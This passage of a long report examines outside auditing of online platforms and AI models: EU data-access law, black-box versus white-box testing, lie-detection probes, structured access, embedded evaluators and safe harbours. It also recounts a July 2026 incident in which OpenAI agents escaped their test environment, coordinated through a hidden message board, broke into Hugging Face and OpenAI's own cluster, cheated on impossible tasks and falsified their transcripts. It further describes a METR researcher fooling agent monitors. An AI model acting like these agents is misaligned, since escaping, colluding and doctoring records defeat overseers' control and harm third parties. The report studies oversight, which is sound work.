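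How well this balance works will depend on the first contested requests. If regulators accept vague claims of secrecy, researchers may receive substitutes that can't answer their questions. But platforms will have good grounds to go to court if regulators reject well-founded claims.

### Researchers in court

If a platform refuses a researcher's request for data, the researcher can complain to a regulator or try to sue. In February 2025, a Berlin court ordered X to give Democracy Reporting International, a non-profit, immediate access to public data on Germany's federal election, which was less than three weeks away. The order was provisional, and X contested it, but the court acted within days, while the Commission's case against X took two years.

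It isn't clear how many researchers can follow that example. In *Digital Services Act*, a summary of the law updated in October, Peers (2026) notes that the EU's courts have not yet decided whether private parties can enforce the Act. Marsh and Seiling find the Commission's decision on X unclear about how a researcher should challenge an unfounded refusal. Until a higher court settles the matter, a researcher who sues risks paying for a case that fails before the judge considers the request for data.

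Companies have also gone to court to escape the stricter rules. Amazon and the clothing retailer Zalando both challenged their designation as very large platforms, lost in the General Court and appealed. Since Article 40 applies only to designated services, a company that won such a case would not have to give researchers data under it.

### The gap in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers many of the systems that the DSA leaves out, including those used for hiring and for deciding who receives welfare benefits. Hartmann and colleagues compared the two laws in 2024 and found that the AI Act gave researchers and civil society no right to data or models. The Act relies heavily on companies assessing their own high-risk systems before sale. Public authorities can demand documents, and the Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate general-purpose models, but academics and journalists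 can't apply to start either process.

The DSA has since narrowed the gap in one place. In August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act* gives the end of December as the deadline for meeting the additional obligations. OpenAI will then have to commission yearly audits of ChatGPT and answer requests from vetted researchers.

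The label fits ChatGPT awkwardly. Bruns reports that the Act has no separate category for very large AI services and that ChatGPT qualified partly because it can now search the web. It is not yet clear how much researchers will be able to learn about the underlying model, as opposed to what the service shows its users. A chatbot with 40 million monthly users in the EU would fall below the threshold, and so would almost any hiring tool, even one that rejected many applicants. The journalists who examined Rotterdam's welfare model would still have to rely on freedom of information law and the city's cooperation.

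## Language models: how much access an auditor needs

Anyone with an account can test a chatbot by typing questions into it, but the leading developers keep their models' weights, training data and most internal test results private. According to Vadlamani and colleagues, a company's own staff usually have white-box access, the auditors it trusts have grey-box access, and academics, campaign groups and users have only black-box access.

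How much query-only access limits an outside auditor depends on the question. Queries alone can give a good estimate of how differently a model treats two groups of people. They are much less reliable for finding out whether a model is lying or has a hidden goal.

### The argument against relying on black-box access

Casper and colleagues published the best-known case for deeper access in January 2024. Three of the 21 authors worked at Apollo Research, which evaluates models and would benefit from more access, but readers can judge the argument without trusting the authors.

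It starts from the fact that a language model accepts far more prompts than anyone could try, so testers have to guess which ones might cause trouble. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that a model gives dangerous instructions in response to one prompt in 10,000. If each randomly chosen prompt has probability p of triggering the failure, then:

chance that n prompts all miss the failure = (1 − p)ⁿ

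If a model fails on one prompt in 10,000, an auditor who tests 10,000 random prompts has a 37% chance of missing the failure. Reducing that chance to 5% would take about 30,000 prompts. Skilled testers do better than random sampling, but mainly at finding failures they have already imagined. They could easily miss a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only when the input contains a secret trigger.

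Casper and colleagues add that the results auditors do get can mislead them. Those results depend on which prompts the auditor chose, and a developer that knows the test can train its model to pass without fixing the underlying fault. Auditors also can't test a model separately from the software around it. When a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a poison, the model may have learned to refuse, or a separate filter may have blocked its answer. The difference matters if someone steals the model and runs it without the filter. Asking the model for its reasons doesn't help much, because a language model's explanation of an answer often doesn't match how it produced that answer.

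White-box access gives the auditor better tools for these problems. The auditor can use gradients to calculate which small changes to an input would push the model towards a harmful answer, instead of guessing. The auditor can also fine-tune the model to see what it would do for someone who had removed its refusals. Researchers have found that fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can undo almost all of a model's safety training.

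The auditor can also study the model's activations. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics. An auditor with black-box access can compare its answers to self-described conservatives and liberals, but finding no difference in a thousand conversations doesn't rule one out in the next. If an auditor with white-box access finds no information about the user's politics in the model's activations, that is stronger evidence, because the model can't adapt its answers to something it doesn't represent.

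Some faults are easier to find in the developer's files. Training data can reveal where a bias came from, and internal test reports show what the developer knew and how it responded. Access to these files, called "outside-the-box" access, also saves time. Fine-tuning a large model can take weeks of adjustment, which an auditor can skip by using the developer's code.

### What the argument leaves open

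Casper and colleagues show that deeper access lets auditors use more techniques, but they say less about how much more those techniques find. Bucknall and Trager (2023) interviewed AI researchers for *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* and found that basic querying, preferably with fine-tuning, was enough for many evaluations at the time. One interviewee was fairly confident that no existing method of interpreting a model's internals could support confident claims about safety. The interviewees expected such methods to become valuable if they matured.

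Cen and Alur point out that black-box testing works for any kind of model and shows how the system will behave in practice. Black-box testers can also borrow from white-box methods. Researchers found some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by developing them on an open model, whose weights anyone could download, and then trying them on the closed ones.

Companies have used such points to argue against deeper access. When Google lobbied the European Union over the draft AI Act in 2021, it claimed that there would always be better ways to check an AI system, such as testing its inputs and outputs, than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated. Neither side had measured how the two kinds of audit compare across tasks.

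### An experiment on access, data and computing power

Goyal and colleagues made such a comparison in November 2026. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to carry out audits of models whose faults they already knew. They then varied three resources:

- access, from the model's output alone to the activations of its hidden layers, the stages of calculation between input and output
- data, meaning the number of queries
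- computing power, measured by the size of the probe.

They repeated every combination 64 times with different random choices. In one task, the probe had to detect whether a developer had given the auditor falsified evidence, and success depended mainly on access.

In another task, the probe had to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers on artificial data, some to have large gaps and others to have small ones, and gave the probe between 4 and 100 queries for each estimate. These were the improvements in its average error, in percentage points:

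| Resource increased | Reduction in the average error |
|---|---|
| Queries, for probes with at least 10,000 parameters | 4 to 10 |
| Size of the probe | 2 to 10 |
| Access to the model's internals | 1 to 3 |

A fairness gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs. To measure it, an auditor mainly needs enough outputs to calculate both averages accurately, and seeing the hidden layers adds little.

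The classifiers had only five input features each, so the exact figures don't transfer to a commercial language model, but the reasoning still applies as long as the question is about average outputs. It is also consistent with past external audits. *Gender Shades* and the audits of Facebook's adverts found large disparities without access to the systems' internals.

### How many queries a fairness audit needs

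An auditor can work out in advance how precise a fairness audit will be. Suppose a company uses a language model to screen CVs, and an auditor sends it n CVs from men and n comparable ones from women. If the model advances a share p₁ of the men and p₂ of the women, then the margin of error on the gap between them, at the usual 95% level of confidence, is:

margin = 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

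With selection rates near 50% and 100 CVs per group, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.0025 + 0.0025), or about 14 percentage points. If the model advances 55 men and 45 women, the measured gap is 10 points. The true gap could be anywhere from 24 points in favour of men to 4 points in favour of women, so the auditor can't rule out that the model treats the two groups alike.

The auditor needs about 770 CVs per group to get the margin down to 5 points, because halving the margin takes four times as many queries. A 10-point gap would then be clear evidence of a difference. Checking four groups, such as Black men, Black women, white men and white women, would take about 3,080 queries.

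Most auditors can afford that many queries if they can send them automatically. But if a developer limits how fast an account can send prompts, or closes accounts that behave like a testing program, outsiders can detect only larger disparities.

The formula accounts only for chance. It assumes that the CVs are a fair sample of the ones the employer receives, and a badly chosen set will give the wrong answer however large it is. The developer may also update the model during the test, in which case the auditor averages results from two different systems.

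### Detecting lies

In Goyal and colleagues' third task, the probe classified whether a language model's reply was a lie. They used four open-weight models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, along with a collection of transcripts called Liars' Bench. In the transcripts used for training, the model first received a separate instruction either to answer truthfully or to deceive, and a user then asked it whether a statement was true. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement that it otherwise answered correctly. They gave the probe the question and reply but not the instruction.

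The researchers scored the probes by AUROC, the same measure as the AUC that the Michigan researchers used for Epic's sepsis alerts. A score of 0.50 is no better than guessing, and 0.90 means that the probe ranks a randomly chosen lie above a randomly chosen honest reply nine times in ten.

| What the probe could see | AUROC with 100 transcripts | AUROC with 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | About 0.73 | 0.90 |
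| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

On average, a probe with access to one hidden layer scored slightly higher with 100 transcripts than a probe without that access did with 3,000. Most of the benefit came from the layer closest to the output, which raised the score by 0.13. Each further layer added 0.01 or less. With 3,000 transcripts, making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

If these results hold more widely, a developer could give auditors most of what they need for this task by showing them one layer's activations, without handing over the weights. Goyal and colleagues suggest that auditors who can't get deeper access could ask for more queries or computing power instead. Any such arrangement would have to vary by model. With only the text of the replies, the probes scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral's model. Mistral's was also the only model for which extra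 data could replace access to hidden layers.

The probes did much worse on unfamiliar lies. The researchers trained them on instructed lies, then tested them on other kinds, such as a model falsely denying that it knew an answer because the user had stated a harmful purpose. With full access and the most data, the average score was 0.99 on familiar lies but 0.67 on unfamiliar ones. For one kind of lie, in which a model under similar pressure picked a different answer from its usual one, the probes for two of the models did no better than guessing.

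More data often made this problem worse. The probes had probably learned to recognise signs that a model was following an instruction to lie, and these signs are absent when it lies for another reason. An auditor worried about deception is usually looking for lies that nobody asked for, so 0.67 is the more relevant figure. But it averages results from only a few kinds of lie, and real ones may differ more.

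Even a probe with a high score can raise mostly false alarms if lies are rare. Suppose a probe catches 90% of lies and wrongly flags 10% of honest replies, and that one reply in 100 is a lie. In 10,000 replies, it would catch 90 of the 100 lies but also flag 990 honest replies, so only about 8% of its alarms would be correct. Hospitals had a similar problem with sepsis alerts.

### A model with a hidden objective

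Liars' Bench tests single replies. A 2025 auditing game was closer to a real investigation. Researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, and auditors had to find out what was wrong with it without being told what to look for. Goyal and colleagues recount that a team with the model's weights and training data found the objective, but a team limited to an API did not.

This supports Casper and colleagues' case on the kind of question where it matters most. But the successful team had both the weights and the training data, so the comparison can't show whether the training data alone would have been enough. There were also only a handful of teams, and some may have been more skilled than others.

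### Trade secrets, stolen weights and privacy

Even if deeper access helps auditors find hidden goals, developers have several good reasons to refuse it. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) set these out in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, after three workshops with evaluators, security specialists and developers. The Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, published the work with support from Google, which has an interest in how much access outsiders get.

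The most serious risk is theft of the weights. They are stored as files, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's filters, remove its safety training and avoid paying for the research that produced it. Hurel and colleagues also worry about stolen passwords, access that nobody cancels when an evaluation ends, and evaluators who alter a model or accidentally expose what they learned. Spies or criminals who can't break into a developer's systems may be able to break into those of a small non-profit with access.

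Trade secrets are harder to protect, because an auditor can remember them after the audit. Bucknall and Trager note that even learning a model's size can encourage rivals to build one as large. Privacy is mainly a problem with training data and users' conversations, which may contain personal details that an audit of the model's behaviour doesn't require.

Casper and colleagues reply that auditors rarely need their own copy of the weights, and that other industries have dealt with similar risks. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends more than 300 inspectors into nuclear facilities. Financial auditors see confidential accounts under nondisclosure agreements, and American law restricts their conflicts of interest. AI companies also accept a comparable risk from their own staff, whom competitors regularly try to recruit.

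The comparison with employees is persuasive about secrets but less so about theft, since each extra person with access gives an attacker another way in. It is also unclear whether a company can discipline outsiders as effectively as its own staff. The objections therefore justify restricting how auditors work more than they justify refusing them all access. They are weakest when a company withholds something of little use to a thief or a competitor, such as the results of an old safety test.

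There is still no agreed rule for how much access an auditor needs. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to give outside evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", but Hurel and colleagues note that it doesn't define "sufficient". Charnock and colleagues try to make the requirement specific by setting out options for how much of the model evaluators can reach, what the company tells them about it, and how long they have.

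### Structured access

Structured access aims to let people examine a model without giving them the means to copy it. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) proposed it mainly as a way to release AI systems safely. A developer that publishes a model can't take it back or control who passes it on. If the developer keeps the model on its own servers, it can let people use it, watch for misuse and withdraw a capability that turns out to be dangerous. OpenAI did this with GPT-3, which approved users could reach only through the company's website and API.

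Shevlane illustrates the alternative with DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft researchers built. They worried that its replies could be offensive, so they published the model but left out the code that made it produce text. People couldn't use the model unless they found substitute code online, which let them use it without restrictions.

The same idea works for audits. Shevlane suggested that developers could let academics remotely run tests on a private model's internals. Drawing on their interviews and a review of published research, Bucknall and Trager worked out what such a service would need. They divide access into five kinds: querying a model, fine-tuning it, inspecting its internals, modifying them, and getting background information such as how the developer trained it. Research on how models work internally needs the most access, since it often involves changing activations to see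 how the output changes.

They recommend that developers build research APIs, which would offer more access than the interface sold to customers. Researchers could see the probability the model gave to each possible next word, fine-tune the model, and compare versions of different sizes or with different training. They could also keep using a version after the company released a newer one. This matters to auditors because they can't repeat a test on a model that is no longer available.

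Other arrangements offer more or less freedom:

| Arrangement | What the auditor can do | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary API | Send large numbers of prompts automatically | Shows little or nothing of the model's internals |
| Research API | Also fine-tune the model, compare fixed versions and run approved tests on its internals | The developer decides which tests the service supports |
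| Mock model and data | Write a test on an imitation, then submit it to run on the real model | The auditor can't explore the real model directly |
| Secure environment at the developer's offices | Inspect weights and activations freely on the developer's computers | Costs more, and the auditor can't take the model away |

A well-designed research API could let auditors run almost any white-box test without seeing the weights. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto" white-box access and acknowledge that nobody has fully worked out how to design one. Withholding the weights doesn't always protect them, because an auditor could reconstruct them from some combinations of weights and activations, but sharing a small part of the weights may be fairly safe. Casper and colleagues therefore want a process in which a developer can object to a particular request and someone else decides.

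Who decides on access affects the auditor's independence. Bucknall and Trager suggest giving the decision to a board separate from the company's own research, with more sensitive access reserved for people who have earned greater trust. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) recommends that governments create an access programme run by an independent intermediary. For platforms covered by the Digital Services Act, a regulator already decides on requests for internal data, but no comparable body decides who may study the inside of a language model.

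Without guaranteed access, evaluators depend on terms that the provider can change. Adan and colleagues studied twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025 and found that evaluators who designed their own tests were at most partly independent if they didn't control the computers, funding or model access the tests required.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, even evaluators companies invited in had little time and saw only part of a model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release comes too late for some dangers. A company's staff may already have been using the model for months, and it could try to escape control during that time. The risk also depends on how well the company monitors its models. A model may also recognise a test and behave better than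 usual.

Companies have started experimenting with deeper access. From late 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates the most capable AI models, reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports on its own models. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team now had "employee-like access". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, desks and access to its internal tools.

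Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information is commercially sensitive or could help people with bad intentions. Outside evaluators can instead see the evidence and tell the public what they conclude. This only works if the public has grounds to trust the evaluators, and Anthropic says they should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially.

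The first results appeared on 5 November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

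METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. This improved on the contracted audits of hiring tools, where readers often couldn't tell what was missing. But METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Although deeper access gave METR a better view, it gave readers little more to examine, and they can't check whether METR chose the right interpretation.

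OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering four organisations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, collected their terms:

- Apollo Research sends six people for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for success. It sets its own priorities within that run.
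- Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of models, helps monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.
- Transluce, a research laboratory, is the fourth assessor.

OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. The confirmation rule protects OpenAI from careless remarks by its staff, but it also gives the company some control over evidence that employees know but nobody has written down.

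Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. The published terms support this, since they give each organisation access to selected models, records and staff for an agreed question, whereas an employee could look into anything worrying they noticed. Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's part looks like contract work. Goodfire reports its findings mainly to the company it audits, so its work is closer to an internal audit than an external one.

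In all of these pilots the company chose the evaluators. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic declined in September 2026 to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute. A month later, Anthropic gave METR desks in its offices. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that access may achieve little if evaluators lack resources or if companies ignore their findings when deciding what to build. Apollo stands to gain from better-funded evaluations, but its warning matches the 2022 field scan, in which most auditors said they had no commitment from the auditee to fix anything.

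### When testing a model breaks the rules

Most auditors will never work inside a developer's offices. They test models as ordinary customers, under terms of service that commonly forbid users to bypass a model's safety measures, reverse-engineer it or collect its outputs automatically. To test whether the safety measures work, an auditor has to try to bypass them, so a competent test can break the contract.

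The company may then close the account, which ends the audit and prevents anyone from checking it with the same access. Adan and colleagues note that researchers who probe models also risk legal threats. In the United States, these can include claims under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, although the courts have narrowed that law's scope. The risk of a lawsuit may lead a graduate student to study something else, even if no company ever sues.

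In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues asked developers to promise not to sue researchers who test a model in good faith and follow the company's rules for reporting what they find (a legal safe harbour). They also asked developers to promise not to suspend these researchers' accounts for this work (a technical safe harbour). Auditors need both, because a researcher who is protected from lawsuits still can't finish a test if the company suspends their account.

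A developer can fairly object that criminals would claim to be researchers, since an account that asks for bomb-making instructions looks the same whoever is behind it. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or other independent bodies could vet researchers in advance, or that companies could review suspensions through an appeals process. Mozilla also recommends safe harbours and fast appeals for researchers. Vetting would help companies tell researchers from criminals, but it would favour people at well-known institutions over independent testers, who have found many faults in AI systems.

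A safe harbour would make black-box audits safer for auditors, but it wouldn't give them deeper access. It would help most with questions that Goyal and colleagues found queries can answer well. To look for hidden goals, auditors would still need an invitation from the developer or a law that grants them deeper access.

### Reporting the flaws

Researchers who find a flaw also need somewhere to report it. Software companies have long had procedures for such reports, and Buolamwini and Gebru borrowed them for *Gender Shades*. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, proposes a similar system for general-purpose AI. Researchers would report flaws on a standard form. Developers would run disclosure programmes that accept reports of a wide range of flaws and protect the people who make them. A shared body would pass each report to everyone it affects.

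The shared body is the main change from privately warning a single company. Attacks developed on open models showed that a prompt that defeats one model's safety measures often works on others. If a researcher tells only one developer, its competitors' products may stay vulnerable. But telling more people also makes a leak more likely before anyone has fixed the problem.

A flaw in a language model can be harder to confirm than a software bug. The same prompt may produce a harmful answer once and a harmless one the next time, so a useful report has to include the version tested and how often the failure occurred. As with face analysis, someone should also test the repaired model on new examples, in case the developer has fixed only the reported ones.

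It isn't clear that any major developer has adopted either of the two proposals in full. Companies have long been more willing to protect people who look for ordinary security bugs. When OpenAI started paying for bug reports in April 2023, it offered a safe harbour to researchers who followed its rules, but the programme excluded problems with its models' outputs. The agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in autumn 2026 cover organisations the companies selected, so they don't protect a researcher whose account a company closes during a test.

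## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident: an investigation on the company's terms

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, some of its AI agents escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform. About 1,200 agents that were meant to work separately had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July and then let three outside researchers study how the agents had behaved.

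On 26 August, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Greenblatt took part under a contract with METR. The report is 91 pages long, and OpenAI's own report, released the same day, is 37, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

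The investigators saw evidence unavailable to customers, who can only query a model. But OpenAI set the dates they could examine, agreed on the questions with them in advance and could remove non-public information from their report. The investigators took no fee, as in an external audit, though OpenAI's control over the text is more typical of a contracted audit.

### What METR asked for and what it got

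The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reported that in late July METR called for independent researchers to lead or closely review investigations into the most serious incidents. METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and that a narrower one could give the public basic facts sooner. On 29 July, METR and OpenAI agreed on a narrow investigation.

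| What METR said investigators need | What they had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | They could run GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| Complete transcripts | About 80 at first and about 1,300 in the end |
| Interviews with staff | They spoke to nine researchers in some depth |
| The ability to search the training data | The agreed questions did not cover training |
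| Weeks or months for a full inquiry | Six days on OpenAI's premises, over three visits |

The seven agreed questions were which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and whether the test itself had contributed. OpenAI requested the last question. Wijk and colleagues found that the test had contributed, because models had to break into each program through a specified flaw, but an estimated 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into that way, and agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat.

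The terms did not cover how OpenAI's training had produced this behaviour. OpenAI's own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), reported that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training had then reinforced it. OpenAI therefore did not blame the test alone, but the outside investigators had no chance to check its explanation or look for others.

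### What only OpenAI has examined

OpenAI set the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. It said it chose the end date because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face was on 13 July, which is also when Hugging Face says it cut the agents off. These dates are reasonable for three people investigating that attack.

But they leave out a lot of related activity. According to OpenAI, agents had been leaving one another messages since May. An internal team noticed some of this late that month, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not realise what was going on. After 13 July the agents turned to OpenAI's own network, and by 19 July they had administrator access to one of its research clusters.

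An accident investigator would want to know why the early warnings did not reach people who could have stopped the tests. Wijk and colleagues could not investigate this because the agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the company's own investigation and its planned remedies. It also excluded checking the claims in OpenAI's report, which they did not see before it was published.

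One of those claims is that OpenAI's current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be true, but OpenAI ran this check after the incident, when it knew what to look for. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the company engaged advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. But these advisers worked for OpenAI, and the account of their role comes from the company.

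The investigators also could not query the research model behind about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a sensible precaution after the model had broken into another company's servers, but it ruled out some of the most informative experiments. With access to the model, the investigators could have put it back in a similar situation, changed one detail, such as whether the task was possible, and seen whether it attacked again.

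### How more data changed the findings

OpenAI originally planned a single two-day visit. The investigators started with about 80 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and about 150,000 entries from the message board. They asked for more and received about 200 more transcripts and the full set of 1.2 million entries, which arrived late on the last day. Most of those entries were fragments of files. Once reassembled, the full set came to more than 70,000 messages and files.

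In their first draft, the investigators wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions because they did not know how OpenAI had put the data together or what was missing. On 3 August they proposed a broader dataset to OpenAI, but offered to go ahead without it if they could describe the gaps. OpenAI chose to go ahead without it, saying the full data would take too long to assemble, and invited them back to ask about the data they had.

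On the second visit, the investigators learned that OpenAI had picked the transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test how complete the set was, they took a random sample of 100 messages, 15 of which concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written those 15. They found only three of the agents.

Three out of 15 is 20%, but with so few messages the true share could plausibly have been anywhere from about 7% to 45%. Even the top of that range meant that most of the relevant activity was missing. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages and traced 25% of them. The margin of error on that figure is:

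1.96 × √(0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 300) ≈ 0.05, or 5 percentage points

OpenAI estimated that the true share was roughly 30%, because its search had probably missed some authors. It then invited the investigators back a third time and gave them about 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had. This time it selected every transcript from the two models that mentioned the main message board in the relevant week. The investigators drew a new sample of 100 messages and traced 93 to the exact action that wrote them. Another six probably came from agents in the set.

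The new data changed the report substantially. The investigators could now see who had written and read each message, and work out the order of events. They discovered that a name which kept appearing on the board belonged to one of the agents, not to a phase of a project as they had thought. They also found that agents had falsified parts of at least 96 of their own transcripts, about 7% of the total. All the cases they found were small and obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones. Such falsification matters for any investigation of this kind because the transcripts are the main evidence.

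The broader set also made it possible to estimate what share of agents joined the attack. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% soon joined. The earlier transcripts could not have been used for this estimate because they came from a search for signs of intrusion, which mostly finds agents that intruded.

OpenAI deserves credit for checking the investigators' test and then supplying data that made the report more thorough. But it was free to stop cooperating after the first visit, and the public report would then have lacked most of these findings.

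### Using one of the models involved to analyse the evidence

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the words and parts of words that a model processes. The three investigators could not read them in six days, so they gave most of the work to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI supplied about $400,000 in credits for this and, at the investigators' request, raised their usage limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. An outsider without the company's help would have struggled to analyse the evidence even if someone had leaked all of it.

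The AI agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, some of it wrong. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. For example, one of those agents had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-looking description, and the agent that summarised the episode did not make clear that this was deceptive.

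GPT-5.6 Sol also powered about 5% of the agents involved in the incident. Wijk and colleagues did not notice it lying in its analysis, but they were not confident they would have caught it. They checked what they could by hand but acknowledge that they often had to trust its work. With more time they could have checked more, though people probably still could not have read everything.

### OpenAI's right to redact

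The investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. According to a statement at the top of the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the text notes it. Such a statement makes it harder for a company to remove an inconvenient finding without anyone knowing.

Readers can't check the reasoning, though. For example, the investigators first calculated that interruptions had erased 7.5% of the agents' running time on the message board. They then concluded that the loss of relevant activity was smaller, about 3% to 4%, but OpenAI redacted why they thought the first figure was too high. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model.

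The private version of the report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI, citing intellectual property, allowed only thirty of them in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others. The paraphrases are less reliable evidence than quotations because the agents wrote in a terse shorthand of their own that the investigators did not always understand. The investigators left out at least one passage that they could not quote and whose meaning they were too unsure of to paraphrase.

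Raw reasoning may reveal something about how a company trains its models, but another seventy short passages probably wouldn't have helped a competitor much. Even with the limit, the outside report included more raw reasoning than OpenAI's technical report. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a critical review, complains that the company's report contains essentially no verbatim model reasoning. OpenAI did quote about fifteen short passages in the accompanying blog post.

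OpenAI also commented on the drafts. In response, the investigators changed the structure, emphasis and tone, and they say they also corrected errors. Auditors often let an auditee check the facts before publication. Comments on emphasis are more worrying, because a report can play down a serious finding without containing a false statement.

### The next invitation

Wijk and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that concern about future investigations influenced some of their decisions as they drafted the report, edited it and dealt with OpenAI's redactions. METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies, and the investigators knew that a report which hurt OpenAI might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in. They stand by their substantive claims and conclusions.

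Both statements can be true, because the investigators might report every finding accurately and still give in on a disputed redaction or soften a sentence. Readers can't tell how much this happened because they can't compare the drafts. Few auditors admit to such pressure, and the admission at least helps readers see where to be careful.

The investigators' worry was reasonable. A company that invites outsiders in gets a detailed public report on its failures, while a competitor that keeps a similar incident to itself gets none. Fewer companies may volunteer if auditors are as harsh as the evidence allows, but the reports become less useful if auditors hold back to keep their access. Even honest auditors can't fully escape this problem if they rely on invitations.

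METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but it still depends partly on developers. Companies including OpenAI and Anthropic have given it access and tokens that it also uses for research and engineering, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. If a company withdrew them, that work would be harder too. METR sometimes evaluates models after release without the developer's involvement, but it could not have investigated the July incident that way.

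### The Frontier Risk Report

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, two months before the incident, depended on the cooperation of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, such as how they used those models. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the study concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company, but METR expected more robust deployments to become much more plausible within months.

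The July incident fits that assessment fairly well. OpenAI's agents used their rebuilt message board for eleven days before a security alert prompted the company to investigate. The company then connected the agents to the Hugging Face attack within a day.

In some ways METR had better access for the earlier study. It could test the companies' best models itself, and one of its researchers spent several weeks inside Anthropic trying to defeat the software that monitors AI agents. Acting in place of a model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But Anthropic was not monitoring the researcher's notes. METR thinks monitors with access to the notes would have caught the plan almost immediately, so defeating them would be very hard for a current model, which has to do much of its thinking in writing.

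The study also shows that goodwill can help auditors learn about incidents. It covered 44 incidents in which agents had acted against their users' intentions, including some that companies had reported privately to METR. An auditor known for embarrassing its sources might never have heard about those. Studying four companies together also keeps any one of them from being the only developer whose problems become public.

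METR argues that regular assessments of whole companies are more promising than tests of one model just before release. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), an interview recorded in May, said a second round would begin within a few months. It also described the findings more strongly than METR had, dropping the word "plausibly". Regular assessments can find weak safeguards before an accident, but an inquiry is still needed afterwards because assessors don't know in advance which weakness will matter.

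### The comparison with air-accident investigators

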